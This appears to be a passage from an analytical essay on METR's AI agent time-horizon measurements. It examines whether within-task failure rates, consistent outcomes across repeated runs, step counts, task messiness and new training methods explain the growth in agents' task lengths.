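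He also warns that nobody knows the horizons at very high success rates. METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data can't show which curve is right, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who needs reliable work.

### Running the same task twice

Hamilton's result could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant failure rates, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that success rates by task length can't distinguish between the two explanations. Whenever each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by at most half, as it does for Opus 4.5, the same curve could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

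Zhao therefore looked at repeated attempts by an agent at the same task. If the agent's failure rate is constant during a task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a similar two-hour task, because both require two hours of work without a failure. If the rate falls during a task, the two one-hour successes should be less likely than the two-hour success, because the agent has to get through the riskier early part twice. If the rate rises, they should be more likely.

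Two successes on one-hour tasks were usually more likely than one success on a two-hour task. By Zhao's median estimate for the leading models on METR's expanded tasks, two one-hour successes were about as likely as one success on an 86-minute task. No formal comparison gave clear evidence, for any model, that the failure rate falls during a task. Given some assumptions, Zhao could reject both a falling and a constant rate for all five leading models on the original tasks. The evidence from the expanded tasks is weaker, because when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results for all ten leading models were compatible with a constant rate.

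A rising failure rate would fit the finding by Sinha and colleagues that mistakes lead to more mistakes. But Zhao notes that the result could equally mean that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard for an AI agent as a one-hour task. The method also assumes that repeated runs of the same task fail independently, and that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption. Zhao's paper is a preprint with one author, who says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. Its negative result, that METR's curves can't show a decline in the failure rate within tasks, is much more secure than its evidence for a rise.

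Halving the error rate doubles the horizon only if the rate is constant throughout the task. In Hamilton's formula, halving the failure rate at every point in a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/k).

| Failure rate within each task | What halving it does to the horizon | Cut in the rate needed for 91-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 3.2 times as long | 15-fold |
| Constant (k = 1) | 2 times as long | 91-fold |
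| Rises (k = 2) | 1.4 times as long | 8,400-fold |

Getting from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 required a 15-fold cut in the failure rate if Hamilton's curve describes what happens within tasks, but a 91-fold cut if the curve reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant failure rates. Zhao's median k for the leading models on the expanded set is close to 2, and a k of 2 would require an 8,400-fold cut in under three years, which is hard to believe. If k is really that high, it seems more likely that long tasks are disproportionately hard for AI agents and that something other than step accuracy explains much of the growth in task length.

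Repeated runs also show that little of the failure is due to luck. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every combination of AI model and task in METR's data, and in 83% of them all the runs had the same result. The usual curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent. If an agent had an even chance of completing a task, five runs would all have the same result only 6% of the time.

So in most cases an agent either succeeds at a task consistently or fails consistently. This fits badly with the idea that agents make random errors on interchangeable steps, because such errors would cause some runs of a task to fail and leave others unaffected. Step errors could still matter if error rates differ so much between tasks that most tasks become near-certain successes or near-certain failures. But we would then need to know why an agent has a high error rate on one task and a low one on another of the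 same length, which an average step accuracy can't explain.

### Human minutes are not steps

Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in the data, and estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks based on which models solved it.

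The difficulty of tasks for AI rose fairly steadily with the time they take humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Under Ord's model, an agent with a half-hour horizon should complete 93% of 3-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute ones, but in METR's data the two were about equally hard for AI. On all twelve of the researchers' measures, the flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, although much of the gain came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

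This affects how anyone counting steps should interpret some of the growth. The rise from 3.5 to 320 minutes is about six and a half doublings, and about three of them lie below 30 minutes, almost entirely within the flat stretch. A model could pass through that stretch with a small improvement. Nguyen and Fithian say that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They question whether METR's time horizons should be read as minutes, but they don't dispute that progress has been exponential. When they estimated each model's ability on a scale without units and rescaled it, the results matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly.

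One plausible reason for the flat stretch is that people spend time on things that take an AI model no steps. A programmer fixing a bug in an unfamiliar library may read its documentation for 25 minutes and then make the change in five. A model that already knows the library needs only the steps from the last five minutes. Ord gives examples at opposite extremes. Routine mathematics takes people a long time and AI very little, while simple spatial reasoning is quick for people but AI systems often fail at it.

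The number of steps per minute can also change from one model to the next. An older agent might edit a program line by line, checking after every change, while a newer one might write the whole program in a single action. If Opus 4.5 needed a fifth as many steps as GPT-4 for the same work, its error rate per step would have had to fall 18-fold rather than 91-fold to explain the growth.

But longer tasks may also contain harder steps, which would make the 91-fold estimate too low. METR's shortest tasks take seconds and test a single skill, while some of its longest are machine-learning research problems with an eight-hour limit. A model that improved its accuracy 91-fold on the steps in short tasks might still make little progress on the research problems. A model that reached a horizon of 320 minutes may therefore have improved by far more than 91-fold on the kinds of steps GPT-4 used to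 fail.

Greg Lewis argues more generally, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size the way the Celsius scale does. If he is right, doubling the time horizon from four minutes to eight isn't necessarily the same improvement as doubling it from four hours to eight, and a straight line on METR's chart doesn't by itself show that the underlying ability is growing at a steady rate.

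### Tasks from real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than ordinary jobs. It scores them on sixteen kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an average of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so unrealistic, and METR's sample of human testers so small and biased, that the graph is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers.

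That criticism matters most for the step argument if METR overestimated human times by a larger proportion on longer tasks, because only then would the growth be misleading. If its testers were slower than typical engineers by the same proportion on every task, all the time horizons would be too long but would still double at the same rate. The bias could have increased recently, since METR had measured so few of its longest tasks. If the experts' guesses for those tasks were twice the true times, one of the latest doublings would not be real.

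METR also cautions, in a passage Witkin quotes, that its tasks are mostly "unpunishing", meaning that an agent can often make a mistake without serious consequences. The product rule assumes that any mistake fails the task, so METR's tasks are poorly suited to showing its effects. A rise in time horizon on these tasks may be due in large part to agents that keep trying until something works.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the work of the company's own researchers to estimate how often agents completed research tasks without help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The last column shows the success rate on shorter tasks squared, following Ord's model.

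| | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours | Constant-rate prediction for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 21% |

In both months, agents did much better on the longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The kind of work also made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI doesn't give the lengths of the tasks in that comparison, so length could account for some of the gap, though probably not all of it.

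Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which would be a doubling every five months. These estimates are rough, and the March value lies outside the range of the data. The growth rate is in line with METR's, but the time horizons are far shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in February.

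Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He reports that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The same two curves partly support this. They put the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though this requires extrapolating a long way from tasks of two hours or more. If agents had simply become more reliable at every step, the 80% horizon should have grown by the same factor as the 50% one. These figures fit better with agents having learned to do some long tasks they previously couldn't do at all, while still failing on many short ones.

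On other kinds of tasks, the time a human needs may not predict AI success well. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and an academic study that found a similar correlation across a broad range of economically relevant work. Where task length hardly affects success, compounding errors can't be the main reason agents fail.

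### Growth without better steps

A series of AI models that never make random mistakes could produce METR's chart with no change in step accuracy. Each model would succeed every time at tasks it had the skills for and fail every time at the rest. Longer tasks tend to need more skills, and each new model would learn a few more, which would let it complete another group of somewhat longer tasks. METR's method would fit a smooth curve to each model's results and find a time horizon that kept growing from one model to the next. The horizon would double at regular intervals if each new batch of skills let models complete tasks twice as long.

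Differences in skill can't fully explain the growth in task length, because real models also make random mistakes. But in 83% of METR's sets of runs, every run had the same outcome, so this explanation may be closer to the truth than one in which all models have the same skills and differ only in how often they make mistakes.

New training methods also explain the recent acceleration more easily than a general fall in errors does. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the January update, attributes the acceleration to the growing share of computing power that developers spend on reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep rising so fast. This explanation would fit the acceleration Epoch AI found on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. But the training, like the better tools that Marcus credits,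 could have improved how well agents check their work and recover from errors rather than their accuracy per step.

### What step logs would show

METR's two public releases contain the results of about 64,000 separate runs, and the analyses by Hamilton, Zhao, and Nguyen and Fithian depend on whether each run succeeded. To find out why horizons grew, researchers would need to go through the runs step by step and record three things for each model. They are the number of steps it takes per minute of human work (n), the share of steps it gets wrong (e), and the share of those errors that end up ruining the task (u). If errors are independent and the rates constant, the 50% time horizon in minutes is about

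h ≈ 0.69 / (n × e × u)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4 took four steps for each minute a human would need, got 10% of them wrong, and failed to recover from half of its errors. Its time horizon would be about 3.5 minutes. Suppose Opus 4.5 took two steps per minute, got 1% wrong, and failed to recover from 11% of its errors. Its time horizon would be about 315 minutes. Both results are close to METR's, but better step accuracy would account for only a tenfold increase out of the total 90-fold. The remaining ninefold increase would come from taking fewer steps and recovering from more errors.

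Researchers would have to compare the two models on the same kinds of step, because a model that gets further into hard tasks also meets harder steps. They would also need to record where each run went wrong. If five runs of a task all fail at the same point, the agent probably lacks a skill, whereas random errors would occur at different points.

Zhao suggests a further experiment in which agents attempt the same task many times at each of several cutoff lengths, with mistakes planted in some runs. This would show directly whether the failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on. If the rate were constant, and the measured n, e and u still gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of only an hour or two, the rest of its 320-minute horizon would have to come from something that a count of wrong steps leaves out, such as choosing a better plan.
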